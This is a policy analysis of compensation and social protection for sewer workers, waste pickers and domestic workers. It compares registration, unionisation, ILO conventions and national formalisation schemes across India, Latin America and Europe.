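Cleaning sewers and septic tanks by hand kills people, mostly through toxic gas. India recorded 471 such deaths between 2019 and October 2025, according to Drishti IAS, which also notes that a 2013 law bans hazardous entry. Most of the workers come from castes once treated as untouchable, and many work informally for contractors. Mechanisation is clearly worthwhile here, and the question is what happens to the men who used to do the work.

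The government responded in 2023–24 with the National Action for Mechanised Sanitation Ecosystem (NAMASTE). Officials find sewer workers, check their details and register them. Registered workers can get protective equipment, health insurance and a subsidy towards a cleaning vehicle, so they can run the machines that replace their manual work.

| Step | Workers, April 2026 | Share of validated workers |
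|---|---|---|
| Registered and validated | 89,248 | 100% |
| Received protective equipment | 87,037 | 98% |
| Covered by health insurance | 76,247 | 85% |
| Received a vehicle subsidy | 983 | 1.1% |

These figures come from a government release reproduced in Ease My Prep's *Empowering Lives* (2026). The 983 workers shared ₹341.7 million for 364 vehicles, or about ₹348,000 per worker. Civilsdaily, a site for civil service candidates, gives a lower count of 810 approved and 147 paid by 31 March 2026. The two counts may cover different periods or kinds of grant, but on either count about 99 per cent of validated workers have had no help to buy a machine. The subsidy covers at most half the cost of a project, so workers have to borrow or save the rest.

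NAMASTE has moved quickly on benefits that are easy to provide once workers are on a list, such as insurance. In August 2025, 54,140 workers were insured, according to the Press Information Bureau's *National Action for Mechanised Sanitation Ecosystem (NAMASTE)* (2025), over 22,000 more than about eight months earlier. But none of the main benefits replaces wages when a sewer worker loses work to a suction truck. Organised sanitation workers did win compensation for deaths in court. In 2014, in a case brought by the campaign group Safai Karamchari Andolan, the Supreme Court ordered ₹1 million for the family of each person killed in a sewer since 1993, and in 2023 it raised the sum to ₹3 million.

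### Waste pickers in Pune and Bogotá

Waste pickers collect recyclable material from streets, bins and dumps and sell it to scrap dealers. They have no employer. When a city modernises its rubbish collection, they lose the material they sell if a company's trucks collect it before they can.

Waste pickers in the Indian city of Pune founded a trade union in 1993 and had identity cards by 1996, according to Pune Municipal Corporation and SWaCH's *Integrating the Informal Sector in Municipal Waste Management*. National rules in 2000 then required cities to organise collection from households, which could have led Pune to hire contractors with trucks. Instead, the city set up a cooperative, SWaCH, with the union in 2007 and gave its members the job of collecting waste door to door. Households pay them a fee, and they can still sell the recyclables. SWaCH has more than 3,500 members, most of them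 women and Dalits, according to the WRI Ross Prize for Cities' *SWaCH Pune Seva Sahakari Sanstha*.

The arrangement has lasted, but the city can change its terms. Members protested outside the city's offices over a long delay before it renewed the contract for five years, according to the Press Institute of India. Punekar News (2024) reported that the contract, which runs to January 2029, allows fines of ₹500 when rubbish is left in public places and lets other organisations take part in the work. In February 2026, however, the city gave SWaCH all the door-to-door collection in one historic district.

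Bogotá's waste pickers formed an association in 1991 and took their case to court. The city was paying large private companies to haul rubbish but paid the pickers nothing for the material they kept out of landfill. Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled for the pickers seven times, according to WIEGO. In March 2013 the city began paying them $44 per ton collected, on top of what scrap dealers gave them (Global Issues, *Waste Pickers in Colombia Earn Formal Recognition*, 2013). The money came from fees that households already paid for rubbish collection (Abizaid 2015, *ARB*), so the city did not need a new tax.

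Many registered pickers saw their earnings double or triple, according to DW. The scheme later spread to other cities, including Medellín, where more than 850 members of waste pickers' organisations began to get monthly payments. *The Collection of Data on Waste Pickers in Colombia, 2012-2022* (Parra and Vanek, 2023) reports that the national government has required every municipality to count its waste pickers since 2014. Some pickers in Bogotá still work outside the system, according to the Latin America Bureau's *Bogota's recyclers fight for inclusion*, so they get only what scrap dealers pay.

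Even with payment by weight, most of the waste pickers' income still depended on how much they could sell and at what price. In June 2025 waste pickers covered Bogotá's main square with plastic bottles to protest falling prices (Associated Press, *Colombian waste pickers inundate iconic Bogota square with plastic bottles*, 2025).

### Did registration decide who got paid?

| Workers | Before the change | What they got | Who got little or nothing |
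|---|---|---|---|
| British dockers | Register from 1947, strong union | Severance pay, about £27,600 on average in 1986 | Workers at other ports and inland depots |
| US West Coast dockers | Union hiring hall from 1934, register by class | Early pensions and a pay guarantee | B-men and casuals |
| Southern cotton workers | No register, a small union that landlords crushed | Nothing for lost work | Nearly everyone |
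| São Paulo cane cutters | Unions, many formal seasonal contracts | Retraining, at most 7,000 places a year | Most cutters, especially migrants |
| Indian sewer workers | Mostly unregistered until the scheme began | Insurance and equipment, vehicle subsidies for about 1% | Anyone needing income |
| Pune waste pickers | Union from 1993, identity cards from 1996 | The collection work itself, with fees | Pickers outside the cooperative |
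| Bogotá waste pickers | Association from 1991, no official register | Payment per ton | Pickers outside the system |

The dockers and the Pune waste pickers fit the idea that workers need to be registered before the machines come. Bogotá does not, because the city drew up its register after the waste pickers had won in court. India also fits poorly, because the government there registered almost 90,000 people in under three years but hardly any of them got money.

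Whether workers were organised is a better guide to who won compensation than whether they were registered. Every group that won substantial and regular payments had a union or association before the change. The tenant farmers of Arkansas and the cane cutters also had unions, but they had no way to make anyone pay. Dockers could disrupt a port, and West Coast employers wanted the union to give up work rules it could enforce. A strike by cane cutters gave the mills another reason to buy harvesters, and sharecroppers could lose their homes just for joining a union. Waste pickers had little power to disrupt anything, but Colombia's constitutional court ruled in favour of those in Bogotá, and those in Pune offered the city a collection service it needed.

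Once a group of workers had won a benefit, registration mattered most in deciding who shared it. A fixed fund gives each person more when fewer people can claim on it, so registered workers have a reason to keep others off the register. The A-men's union agreed to reserve the fund for "fully registered" men, which excluded the B-men and casuals already working beside them. The British register also excluded some workers, but by port rather than seniority. Both deals benefited the men they covered and relied on others to do the remaining work.

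Seven groups are too few to separate these causes. Strong unions tend to win registers, so dockers might have done nearly as well without a register. Compensating dockers also cost little compared with what containers saved, which would not have been true of the hundreds of thousands of people who picked cotton. Historians are also more likely to have written about workers who fought than about those who quietly found other work, so other groups may have done fine with neither a union nor a register. The cotton workers who left for Detroit in the 1940s, before the machines reached their county, are probably one such group.

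## What has ratification of conventions on domestic and informal work changed?

The ILO adopted its dock work convention after dockers in Britain and on the US West Coast had won their settlements, and neither country has ratified it. Domestic workers lack the bargaining power that dockers had from being able to shut down ports, so a treaty could matter more to them. The ILO adopted their convention, No. 189, in 2011, and 40 states had ratified it by October 2026. Many countries have improved their laws since 2011, whether or not they ratified the convention, but more than four in five domestic workers still have informal jobs.

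### What a state takes on by ratifying

Convention No. 189 binds a country from twelve months after the ILO registers its ratification. The text in the ILO's *Decent Work for Domestic Workers* (2011) allows a state to withdraw only in the first year after each ten-year period ends. The first such year ended in September 2024, and the next begins in 2033.

A state that ratifies a convention of this type must report on what it has done, normally every six years. It must send copies to employers' and workers' organisations, which can add their own comments. A Committee of Experts, made up of 20 independent jurists, then compares the country's law and practice with the convention. According to the ILO's *Implementation of International Labour Standards for Domestic Workers* (2017), the committee publishes "observations" on fundamental problems in its annual report. It sends technical questions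 straight to the government as "direct requests", which do not appear in the annual report.

Each June, government, employer and worker delegates at the International Labour Conference question governments on about two dozen of the experts' cases. A union or an employers' organisation can also make a formal claim that a state is breaking a convention it has ratified. Another state that has ratified the convention can file a complaint, which may lead to a commission of inquiry. Domestic workers cannot bring cases themselves, and few belong to a union that could do it for them.

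The ILO cannot fine a government. It relies on publicity and repeated questions, which can go on for years. Uruguay's business chambers first complained in 2009 about a new collective bargaining law, because they wanted to negotiate with unions without the state. In June 2026 the ILO was still urging Uruguay to change the law, according to Subrayado's *Tras reclamo de empresarios, OIT instó a Uruguay a modificar la ley*.

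### What the Domestic Workers Convention requires

The convention's main principle is that domestic workers should be treated no worse than other workers in the same country. Some of its duties are fixed and others leave governments a lot of room:

| Subject | What the state must do | Room it has |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly rest | Guarantee at least 24 hours in a row | None |
| Payment | Require direct payment at least once a month | It may allow a limited part in kind |
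| Minimum wage | Include domestic workers in any minimum wage that exists | It need not create one |
| Hours, overtime and paid leave | Move towards equal treatment | It may allow for the special nature of domestic work |
| Social security, including maternity | Offer conditions no worse than other workers have | It may phase them in, with no deadline |
| Inspection | Set up inspection, enforcement and penalties | It decides when inspectors may enter a home, with respect for privacy |

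Under the convention, the hours a live-in carer must spend in the house at night in case her patient calls count as work only to the extent that national rules provide. A state can also ratify the convention and still require the occupant's consent or a court order before an inspector enters a home. In Mauritius, by contrast, regulations on employees' lodgings let labour officials enter residential premises without the occupier's permission, according to the ILO's 2017 brief, which draws largely on the experts' comments.

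Social security matters most to someone who has lost her job. Unemployment benefit is one of its nine branches in ILO law. The ILO suggests that a government might begin with one or more benefits, in one part of the country or for one category of domestic work, and extend them later. A state could therefore start with maternity benefit in its capital and add unemployment benefit last.

The convention does not give domestic workers a right to severance pay. It requires states to ensure that they know their terms of employment, including any notice period. Under Recommendation No. 201, adopted alongside the convention, live-in workers should get reasonable notice and time off to look for another job and somewhere to live, but recommendations do not bind states. If a family buys a robot and dismisses its cleaner, the most she can expect under the convention is what her country gives other dismissed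 workers. In a country without unemployment insurance, she would get no unemployment benefits.

A state can also leave out limited groups of domestic workers who raise special problems. It has to name them in its first report, give its reasons, and later report what it has done to cover them. The definition of a domestic worker excludes people who do domestic work only occasionally and not as an occupation, but it includes a woman who makes her living by cleaning a different house each day, if the law treats her as an employee.

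### Which states have ratified

In 2011, 396 delegates voted for the convention, 16 voted against and 63 abstained. Ten states had ratified it by October 2013, according to NTUC Phl's *ILO Governing Body reviews progress on the situation of domestic workers worldwide*, and 24 had by September 2017. Ratifications have fallen from about four a year at the start to fewer than two a year since 2017. Nearly four in five of the ILO's 187 member states have not ratified the convention.

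Assis (2023), in *Decent Work for Domestic Workers*, counted 31 ratifications, 18 of them in Latin America and the Caribbean. She attributes the region's share partly to governments' willingness to regulate a large source of jobs, and perhaps above all to domestic workers' long history of organising there. Ratification is particularly low in Asia and the Arab States, the ILO director Sahra Razavi told journalists in October 2026 (UN News).

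This pattern limits what ratification could have achieved. The convention works mainly by changing laws, but in Latin America the usual problem is that employers ignore the law. Ratifications are fewest in Asia and the Arab States, where gaps in the law cause most of the informality.

### Home workers and the wider informal economy

Women who sew or assemble goods at home for a contractor have had a convention for longer than domestic workers have. The ILO adopted its *Convention (No.177) concerning Home Work* in 1996, and it came into force in 2000. It covers people who work at home, or in another place they choose, on a product or service that the employer specifies, unless they are independent enough to count as self-employed under national law. States that ratify it must have a policy of treating homeworkers, as far as possible, the same as other employees, including on pay, training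 and social security.

Home work often runs through middlemen, so it is hard to tell who owes the worker anything. Where a state permits middlemen, the convention requires laws or court decisions to settle which duties fall on the employer and which on the middleman (ILO). A woman whose middleman stopped bringing her shirt collars would then at least know whom she could claim against. A data labeller paid by the page might also count as a homeworker, if she is not independent enough to be self-employed.

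Only 13 countries had ratified the convention on home work by June 2026, according to *Calls and Campaigns* (2026) from the International Federation of Workers' Education Associations (IFWEA). Neither the United States nor Kenya has ratified it, so it would not help the labellers in Fresno or Nairobi. No South Asian state has ratified it either, although the region has a large share of the world's home-based garment workers. Employers' delegates had opposed a convention on home work from the start, and most abstained in the 1996 vote.

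Recommendation No. 204 of 2015 is much broader. It covers own-account workers, family workers and employees working off the books. Under it, governments should help these workers into the formal economy without destroying their livelihoods, and should keep formal jobs from becoming informal. Formal jobs did become informal in the Latin American districts where robots replaced factory workers. But states cannot ratify a recommendation and only occasionally have to answer the ILO's questions about it, so there is no regular supervision and no list of ratifying countries to compare. The convention on platform work, adopted in June 2026, has no track record yet either.

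### Have domestic workers' jobs become more formal?

The law has improved. According to the ILO's 2017 brief, 10 per cent of domestic workers in 2010 had the same protection under general labour law as other workers, and 29.9 per cent had no labour law protection. The ILO's next review put the share with no protection at 36.1 per cent in 2020, which looks like a step backwards.

However, the first figure is based on an estimate of 52.6 million domestic workers and the second on 75.6 million, partly because the ILO found many more domestic workers in large countries whose laws exclude them. After allowing for this, the ILO concluded in 2021 that the share with no protection had fallen by more than 16 percentage points.

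Informality and pay have not improved in the same way:

| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic workers (million) | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| In informal jobs (million) | 61.4 | 66.5 |
| In formal jobs (million) | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| Informal share (%) | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| Monthly pay as a share of other employees' pay (%) | 56.4 | 53.3 |

By these estimates, there are about 700,000 fewer formal domestic workers than in 2019. Yet informality fell or held steady in 91 of the 140 countries with comparable data, which have almost 70 per cent of the world's domestic workers, according to IPS's *La informalidad sigue castigando al trabajo doméstico* (2026). It rose in the other 49.

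The informal share of domestic workers can fall in every country and still rise overall if the number of domestic workers grows fastest where informality is highest. Suppose two countries have 100 domestic workers each, with 50 per cent informal in the first and 95 per cent in the second, or 72.5 per cent overall. If the rates fall to 48 and 94 per cent while the second country's workforce grows to 150, the overall share rises to 75.6 per cent.

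The ILO gives this as the main reason for the higher global figure. As a rough estimate, adding Africa's 4.2 million extra workers to the 2019 total, at the region's 2025 informality rate of 93.3 per cent, raises the world share from 81.2 to about 81.9 per cent, which is about a third of the rise. The rest must come from growth in high-informality countries elsewhere, real increases in some of the 49 countries, or changes in the data.

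Changes in the data are a serious possibility, because the published rate for Europe and Central Asia fell implausibly steeply. When a regional figure can move that far, a global rise of 1.9 points is weak evidence of a real increase. The safest reading is that the informal share has stayed at roughly four in five, while most countries made some progress or at least did not get worse.

The same caution applies to the pay figures. IPS reports that domestic workers' wages rose in many countries, but more slowly than other employees' wages. It also reports that countries with large domestic workforces and wide pay gaps now count for more in the average.

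### Did ratification cause the improvements?

The country counts, as IPS reports them, do not separate states that ratified from those that did not. Even separate counts would not show whether ratification led to better laws, because governments that ratify often already wanted to protect domestic workers or faced well-organised unions, and they might have improved their laws anyway.

The order of events helps a little. Six South American countries passed their main domestic work laws at these dates:

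| Country | Main law | Ratification |
|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 2003 | 2013 |
| Uruguay | 2006 | 2012 |
| Argentina | 2013 | 2014 |
| Brazil | 2015 | 2018 |
| Paraguay | 2015 | 2013 |
| Peru | 2020 | 2018 |

The first four countries legislated before they ratified, so ratification could not have bound them to do so. The negotiations may still have influenced Argentina and Brazil, since both legislated after 2011. Paraguay and Peru ratified before they legislated, which is consistent with ratification having pushed legislators to act. But domestic workers' organisations there campaigned for both the law and the treaty, so their pressure could explain both.

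Assis made the most direct comparison, checking the laws of 17 Latin American and Caribbean countries against the convention. The three that had not ratified it, El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras, had wider gaps between the rights of domestic workers and those of other workers. She found that ratification often did not lead to legal reform. In most countries, domestic workers had the same minimum wage and weekly rest as other workers, but only half gave them similar working hours.

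Three countries that did not ratify are too few to show much, especially since all three are poorer than most of those that did. Assis also compared only laws, not what workers receive. Her findings fit the view that countries ratify after they already have good laws at least as often as ratifying leads them to pass such laws.

Researchers have tried harder to isolate the effect of ratifying other ILO conventions. David Strang and Patricia Chang (1993) found that ratifying the ILO's social security conventions was associated with later increases in welfare spending in industrialised countries, but not in poorer ones. Bernhard Boockmann (2010) studied the conventions on the minimum age for work and found no clear sign that ratification had raised school attendance or cut child labour. Dursun Peksen and Robert Blanton (2017) found that countries that had ratified the ILO's core conventions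 tended to respect workers' rights less in practice than those that had not. They suggest that some governments ratify because it looks good and requires little of them.

A government with a bad record may ratify a treaty to answer its critics, so Peksen and Blanton's result does not show that ratification harms workers. These studies also cover older conventions, which mostly concern workers whose employers are easier to find. Still, they give little reason to expect ratification alone to have a large effect in poor countries. Rich countries have the inspectors and insurance funds to carry out what they ratify, which may be why Strang and Chang found an effect there.

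A similar test of Convention No. 189 would be difficult. Only 40 states have ratified it, many of them in one region, and global estimates of informality among domestic workers exist for just a few years. Comparing ratifiers with non-ratifiers could also miss part of the convention's effect, because it can influence non-ratifiers too. According to the ILO's 2017 brief, governments regularly read the experts' comments on other countries and sometimes change their own laws as a result.

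### Reform without ratification, and ratification without enforcement

By 2017, 30 states had reformed their law or policy on domestic work without ratifying the convention, more than the 24 that had ratified it. Thailand gave domestic workers a weekly day off and paid holidays in 2012. Kuwait's 2015 law gave them a weekly day off, paid annual leave, a 12-hour limit on the working day, and a month's wages for each year of service when the contract ends. The end-of-contract payment is more than the convention requires. But the law was weak on enforcement and had no system for inspecting homes.

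Enforcement can also come before ratification. In 2011, two years before Ecuador ratified the convention on domestic work, its labour ministry worked with a domestic workers' association in Guayaquil to carry out 14,000 home inspections in middle- and upper-class areas.

Other states ratified and changed little. Germany, where the convention has been in force since 2014, told the ILO that ratification required no change in its law. The Committee of Experts was not satisfied and sent a direct request about implementation in 2017, according to a summary of Anne Trebilcock's research on Regulating for Globalization (2018). One difficulty is that Germany's working time law exempts people who live with those they care for. In 2021 the Federal Labour Court ruled that a Bulgarian live-in carer was entitled to the minimum wage for time on call as well as active work. The ruling rested on Germany's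 minimum wage law, so it is weak evidence of the convention's influence.

The Philippines ratified the convention on domestic work in 2012 and a few months later passed a law giving domestic workers the right to a written contract and social insurance, but most employers ignored it. In a 2019 government survey, 2.5 per cent of domestic workers had a written contract, and 83 per cent had no social security cover. The ILO's expert committee can ask the government about such figures, but it cannot register the households that employ domestic workers.

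South Africa ratified the convention on domestic work in 2013 but continued to exclude domestic workers from its compensation scheme for workplace injuries. The exclusion was hard to challenge as a clear breach because the convention lets states phase in social security. The Constitutional Court ended the exclusion in 2020, in a case brought by the daughter of a domestic worker who had drowned in her employer's swimming pool. The court relied mainly on the country's own constitution.

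The ILO experts' survey of law and practice, *Securing decent work for nursing personnel and domestic workers* (2022), also identifies the lack of effective coverage as the main obstacle to social protection for domestic workers. For most domestic workers in Latin America, further ratifications would change nothing, because their governments have already ratified and their employers still don't pay contributions.

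### No roadmap in Montevideo

The ILO and the International Social Security Association held a global conference on domestic work in Montevideo from 3 to 5 November 2026. Governments, employers and more than 40 domestic worker leaders met to agree on a roadmap for putting the convention into practice, but they did not reach agreement, according to IDWF's *15 Years After C189* (2026).

Domestic workers had brought proposals on formalisation, social protection, wages, labour inspection, recruitment and access to justice. They wanted commitments because the rights they won in 2011 had not reached most of them. IDWF called the outcome a serious disappointment. Its vice-president, June Barrett, said that tripartism, the ILO's practice of deciding jointly with governments, employers and unions, must be "a bridge to justice, not a barrier to progress". Her remark suggests that workers blamed governments,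 employers or both, but the federation named neither when it announced the result.

It is not publicly clear what divided the groups in Montevideo, but their arguments over the convention itself may give some idea. In 2010 employers' delegates wanted a recommendation instead of a convention, arguing that few states would ratify detailed rules for private homes. The number of ratifications partly supports that prediction. The British government abstained in 2011, arguing that an elderly person who employs a carer could not meet the same health and safety standards as a large company. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which all have many migrant domestic workers, also abstained.

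These objections have some merit. A household has no payroll department, and a family that finds the rules too complicated can easily pay in cash. But these problems are a better reason to simplify registration and keep contributions low than to leave domestic workers out, and a roadmap could have included both measures.

The conference's failure changes nobody's legal obligations, because a roadmap would not have bound any state. Unions in countries that have not ratified probably lost the most, because they could have held their governments and employers' associations to a plan both had accepted, without first winning ratification.

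## How did some countries bring domestic workers into coverage in practice?

Uruguay has done more than most countries to register domestic workers. The share of them without social insurance fell from 67 per cent in 2006 to 41.8 per cent in 2023. South Africa, Brazil and Spain also gave domestic workers ordinary labour rights, with more mixed results. Argentina, Belgium and France used public money to make it cheaper for households to hire legally. Most of these governments changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which change produced the results.

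### Uruguay: a law, wage bargaining and a simpler bill

Uruguay has set wages by collective bargaining since 1943 and has had a national minimum wage since 1969, but it excluded domestic workers from both until a law of November 2006. That law also gave them an eight-hour day, severance pay and unemployment insurance, which was the last ordinary working-age benefit they lacked.

In Uruguay, households that employed domestic workers had no association to represent them in bargaining. The labour ministry asked the League of Housewives, a consumer group, to take on this role, and its members voted to accept. The wage council for domestic work first met on 19 August 2008, and that date is now a paid holiday for domestic workers, according to *Trabajo Doméstico Remunerado en Uruguay* (2024), a review by BPS, the country's social insurance agency.

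A household that hires a cleaner has to register as if it were a firm, but the agency does most of the paperwork. It works out the contributions and sends a bill that names the worker and includes her accident insurance. This help matters because 43 per cent of the heads of these households are over 60. Workers also gained a reason to ask for registration when a health reform extended medical cover to the children and partners of insured employees.

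| Not registered for social insurance (%) | 2006 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic workers | 67.0 | 47.7 | 41.8 |
| All workers | 35.0 | 24.7 | 23.7 |

Registration rose among workers generally in these years, because Uruguay's economy was growing and the government was promoting formal work in all sectors. It rose by 25 percentage points among domestic workers and 11 among all workers, so the reforms aimed at domestic work may account for about 14 points. That is a rough upper guess, since no researcher has compared Uruguay with a similar country that did not reform. By comparison, the formal share of domestic workers across Latin America and the Caribbean rose by about 4 points from 2012, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Public Policies for Unlocking the Value of Paid Domestic Labor*.

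The timing suggests that the law did little by itself. According to UETSS, the labour ministry's research unit, the share of domestic workers with social insurance rose from 33.1 per cent in 2006 to 35.9 per cent in 2009, a smaller rise than for all workers, and then to 51.8 per cent by 2014. By then the wage council was meeting, the health reform was in force and the agency had added accident insurance to its bill, so any of the three could have helped.

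The unregistered share of domestic jobs kept falling between 2016 and 2023, but unlike the earlier gains, this was most likely because unregistered jobs disappeared. The number of jobs that households had registered barely rose, from 73,296 to 74,231, while domestic work fell from 13 to 10.5 per cent of women's employment.

Inspection probably mattered less than the law's reputation suggests. The agency has handled about 800 domestic work cases a year since 2007. About 8 per cent of Uruguayan households, or roughly 100,000 homes, employ a domestic worker, so fewer than one in a hundred of them has a case in an average year. Almost half of the 700 cases in 2023 began when a woman applied for her pension, often long after the contributions should have been paid. Complaints from workers fell from 1,163 in 2007 to 236 in 2023. Better compliance may explain part of the fall, but workers outside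 the capital complain less often, and the agency thinks personal ties in small towns may discourage them.

### South Africa: a minimum wage with almost no enforcement

South Africa's first minimum wage for domestic workers took effect on 1 November 2002. In cities, the rate for full-time work was 4.10 rand (about 41 US cents) an hour. That was about one and a half times what the typical domestic worker earned, a very large increase for a minimum wage law. From April 2003, employers also had to register their domestic workers for unemployment insurance.

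Dinkelman and Ranchhod (2011), in *Evidence on the Impact of Minimum Wage Laws in an Informal Sector*, measured what happened in the first 16 months. They used the fact that the same minimum demanded more of employers in some provinces than in others, and calculated a gap for each province *j*:

$$\text{gap}_j = \ln(\text{minimum wage}) - \ln(\text{median domestic wage in province } j \text{ before the law})$$

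The gap would be 0.72 with a median wage of 2 rand and 0.16 with a median wage of 3.50 rand. If the law raised wages, they should have risen more where the gap was wider, and they did. The estimated effect was 13 to 15 per cent. The wages of low-skilled men in factories, whom the law did not cover, did not follow this pattern, so a general boom in the poorer provinces is an unlikely explanation.

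Officials did little to enforce the law. They carried out no inspections for ten months, then checked 1,600 households and found that a quarter were complying. Wages rose as much in districts without a government labour office as in districts with one. Many employers raised pay, but not all the way to the minimum. Dinkelman and Ranchhod conclude that some households changed what they paid because they learned from the law what was expected, even though they were unlikely to be punished.

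The share of domestic workers with a written contract more than doubled, from about 10 per cent in 2001, and the share whose employers paid into unemployment insurance rose by 18 to 20 percentage points. These are simple before-and-after changes, and they appeared in all types of province. The insurance rule and the minimum wage came within five months of each other, so the rise in contributions can't be attributed to the wage law.

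Registration grew quickly at first. By 2008 employers had registered more than 600,000 of the country's roughly one million domestic workers with the insurance fund. But registration did not guarantee that households kept paying, and when the country locked down in 2020, many domestic workers found they had no record to claim on.

Injury cover took much longer. In *Mahlangu* (2020), the Constitutional Court ended the exclusion of domestic workers and backdated the ruling to April 1994, so that families could claim for old accidents. But households have to register with separate funds for injury cover and unemployment insurance, a problem that Uruguay's single bill avoids.

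### Brazil: new rights for monthly workers, none for day workers

Brazil amended its constitution in April 2013 to give domestic workers the same rights as other employees. The eight-hour day and overtime pay applied at once. Most of the other rights, including compulsory severance savings and unemployment insurance, required another law, passed in June 2015. That October the government opened a website where an employer enters the worker's pay and receives one monthly bill for all taxes and contributions.

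Brazil's 2015 law covers people who work for the same household more than two days a week. Brazilians call them *mensalistas* (monthly workers) and those who come once or twice a week *diaristas* (day workers). A family that cuts its cleaner from three days to two no longer owes her any of the new rights.

Two evaluations disagree about whether the reform increased formality. *Effects of Domestic Worker Legislation Reform in Brazil* (Costa, Barbosa and Hirata, 2016) compared domestic workers with similar workers in other jobs between 2012 and 2014, and found higher formality, shorter hours and no effect on monthly workers' wages. *Effects of Labor Market Regulation for Underprivileged Workers* (2023) tracked the same individuals over time, using data up to 2016 that cover the 2015 law. It found slightly shorter hours and no effect on wages or formality.

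The results may differ partly because the group of monthly workers changed. If 40 of 100 monthly workers are registered and ten of the unregistered ones become day workers, the registered share rises from 40 to 44 per cent even though no more workers are registered. A summary of the earlier study, IPC-IG's *Les effets de la reforme de la legislation applicable aux travailleuses domestiques*, accepts that such a shift could explain part of the result. The later study avoids this problem by following individuals, which is a reason to trust it more. However, its final years coincide with a deep recession, when households had less money to register workers.

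Over the longer term, the number of domestic workers with a signed work card fell from about 1.9 million in 2013 to about 1.5 million in 2022, according to official surveys, and the share working by the day grew. In an interview for the amendment's tenth anniversary, a worker told the public news agency Agência Brasil (2023) that the amendment was both a joy and a disappointment. She said many employers still don't register anyone, and an unregistered worker who loses her job has to sue to get anything. The pandemic caused much of the job loss after 2019, so the fall doesn't show that the law failed, but a website and a full set of rights were not enough to keep registration from falling.

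### Spain: unemployment insurance by court order

Spain covered domestic workers under most of its social insurance but not unemployment insurance. In 2019 a domestic worker asked, with her employer's agreement, to start contributing to unemployment insurance, and the authorities refused. The case went to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2022 that the exclusion was indirect sex discrimination, since nearly all the workers it affected were women.

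Spain had defended the exclusion by arguing that cover would raise costs, destroy jobs and encourage fraud that nobody could detect inside private homes. The court pointed out that private gardeners and drivers also worked for households and already had unemployment cover.

Spain changed its rules by decree in September 2022. Contributions to unemployment insurance and to the fund that covers unpaid wages became compulsory for domestic workers on 1 October, and the state pays 80 per cent of the employer's share of both. A worker needs 360 days of contributions to claim the main unemployment benefit, so the first of these claims came about a year later. The decree also ended the employer's right to dismiss a domestic worker without giving a reason.

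The 2022 reform immediately changed coverage for the roughly 375,000 people already registered. It does not seem to have drawn others in, as the number of registered workers has since fallen slowly. By contrast, registration grew from about 300,000 to more than 400,000 in the two years after a 2012 reform, when Spain moved domestic workers into its general social security scheme and made employers contribute from the first hour of work. No study isolating the effect of either reform has settled the matter, but the difference makes sense because the 2012 rule targeted undeclared jobs, while the 2022 rule improved the coverage that came with declared ones.

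### Weak take-up in Mexico and the Philippines

Mexico also acted after a court ruling. In 2018 its Supreme Court found that excluding domestic workers from compulsory social security was discriminatory. A voluntary pilot followed in 2019, and in 2022 Congress made registration compulsory. The system suits workers with several employers because each household pays contributions for the days they work there, and the social security institute adds up the days.

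Very few domestic workers in Mexico joined the social security system after the 2022 law. Unions say 95 per cent remain outside it, according to Mexico News Daily's *Despite 2022 law, most domestic workers still lack IMSS benefits*. Unions have an interest in stressing the failure, but the official count soon after the law passed was also low, at tens of thousands out of more than two million workers.

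Under the Philippines' 2013 law, domestic workers must join three public funds, for social security, health insurance and housing savings, and employers are also asked to register them at the local village or neighbourhood office. The household pays the whole contribution for low-wage workers. A 2019 government survey showed that most households were still ignoring the law.

In both countries the state made a rule and relied on households to come forward. South African households were hardly more likely to be punished, yet many of them did respond. One possible reason is that a minimum wage is a single number that employers and workers can learn from the radio, and that workers can ask for. Registration, by contrast, takes an hour, costs money every month and brings benefits that may be decades away.

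### Paying households to declare their workers

From late 2005, Argentina let people who paid income tax deduct a domestic worker's wages and contributions if they registered her. Few households earned enough to pay the tax, so Boruchowicz (2021), in *The Effects of Public Policies on Informal Labor*, compared cities where more than 5.5 per cent of people earned above the tax threshold with cities where fewer did, before and after the change. She then made the same comparison for low-skilled women in other jobs, to remove the effect of anything that affected all low-skilled women in the richer cities.

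Registration of domestic workers rose by 5.7 percentage points relative to the other women, and by a further 8.5 points in the richer cities. Unemployment did not rise in the richer cities relative to the others. As a check, Boruchowicz repeated the analysis as if the reform had happened in 2003 or 2004 and found no effect, as expected. Her estimate is limited because she could not see which workers had an employer who took the deduction and had to rely on where the workers lived.

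Argentina then passed a fuller law in 2013, with paid holidays and maternity leave. Registration rose less among mothers with children under 18 than among mothers of older children. Mothers with younger children could draw a state child allowance meant for informal and unemployed workers, and many feared they would lose it if they registered. The rules let them keep it, but official web pages contradicted one another. Santiago Levy described the same disincentive in Mexico, but in Argentina the loss was mostly imagined. Interviews in Uruguay revealed similar confusion about whether registration affects other benefits.

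Belgium's service vouchers are the best-known subsidy for domestic work. Since 2004, households have been able to buy a voucher for each hour of cleaning, ironing or similar work and give it to a worker employed by a licensed company. In the mid-2010s a voucher cost the household about €9, or less after tax relief, and the state added enough for the company to receive about €22. The company handles contracts, insurance and holidays, so a cleaner with six clients has one employer.

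By then the scheme employed about 150,000 people and cost nearly €2 billion a year before any savings, or about €13,000 per worker. Most of the jobs are part-time, so a full-time job costs considerably more. The state recovers part of this, perhaps half, through taxes, contributions and lower unemployment benefits. But some of these workers would have found declared jobs anyway. If a quarter would have, each extra job costs nearer €17,000 before savings.

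France has kept the household as the employer. The family declares the hours online, the contributions agency calculates what it owes and produces the payslip, and a tax credit returns half the cost. The credit costs the state several billion euros a year. It is fair to object that the subsidies in all three countries go first to families who can afford help at home, and that Argentina's went only to those rich enough to pay income tax. But Boruchowicz's results suggest that households respond to the price of registration. A poor country could start with the online declaration, which is the cheaper half of the French model.

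### Which tools seem to work

| Tool | Where | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| One bill or website for all contributions | Uruguay, Brazil, France | Helps employers who are willing to comply. Brazil shows that it is not enough alone |
| Contributions from the first hour | Spain from 2012 | A large rise in registration, with no comparison group |
| Adding up several employers | Mexico, France, Belgium (through a company) | Essential for day workers. Mexico shows that it does not create take-up |
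| Tax relief or vouchers | Argentina, Belgium, France | The best evidence of an effect on registration, from Argentina, but vouchers are expensive |
| Inspection | Uruguay, South Africa | Too rare to judge |
| Bargaining or a minimum wage | Uruguay, South Africa | Raises pay, even for some unregistered workers |

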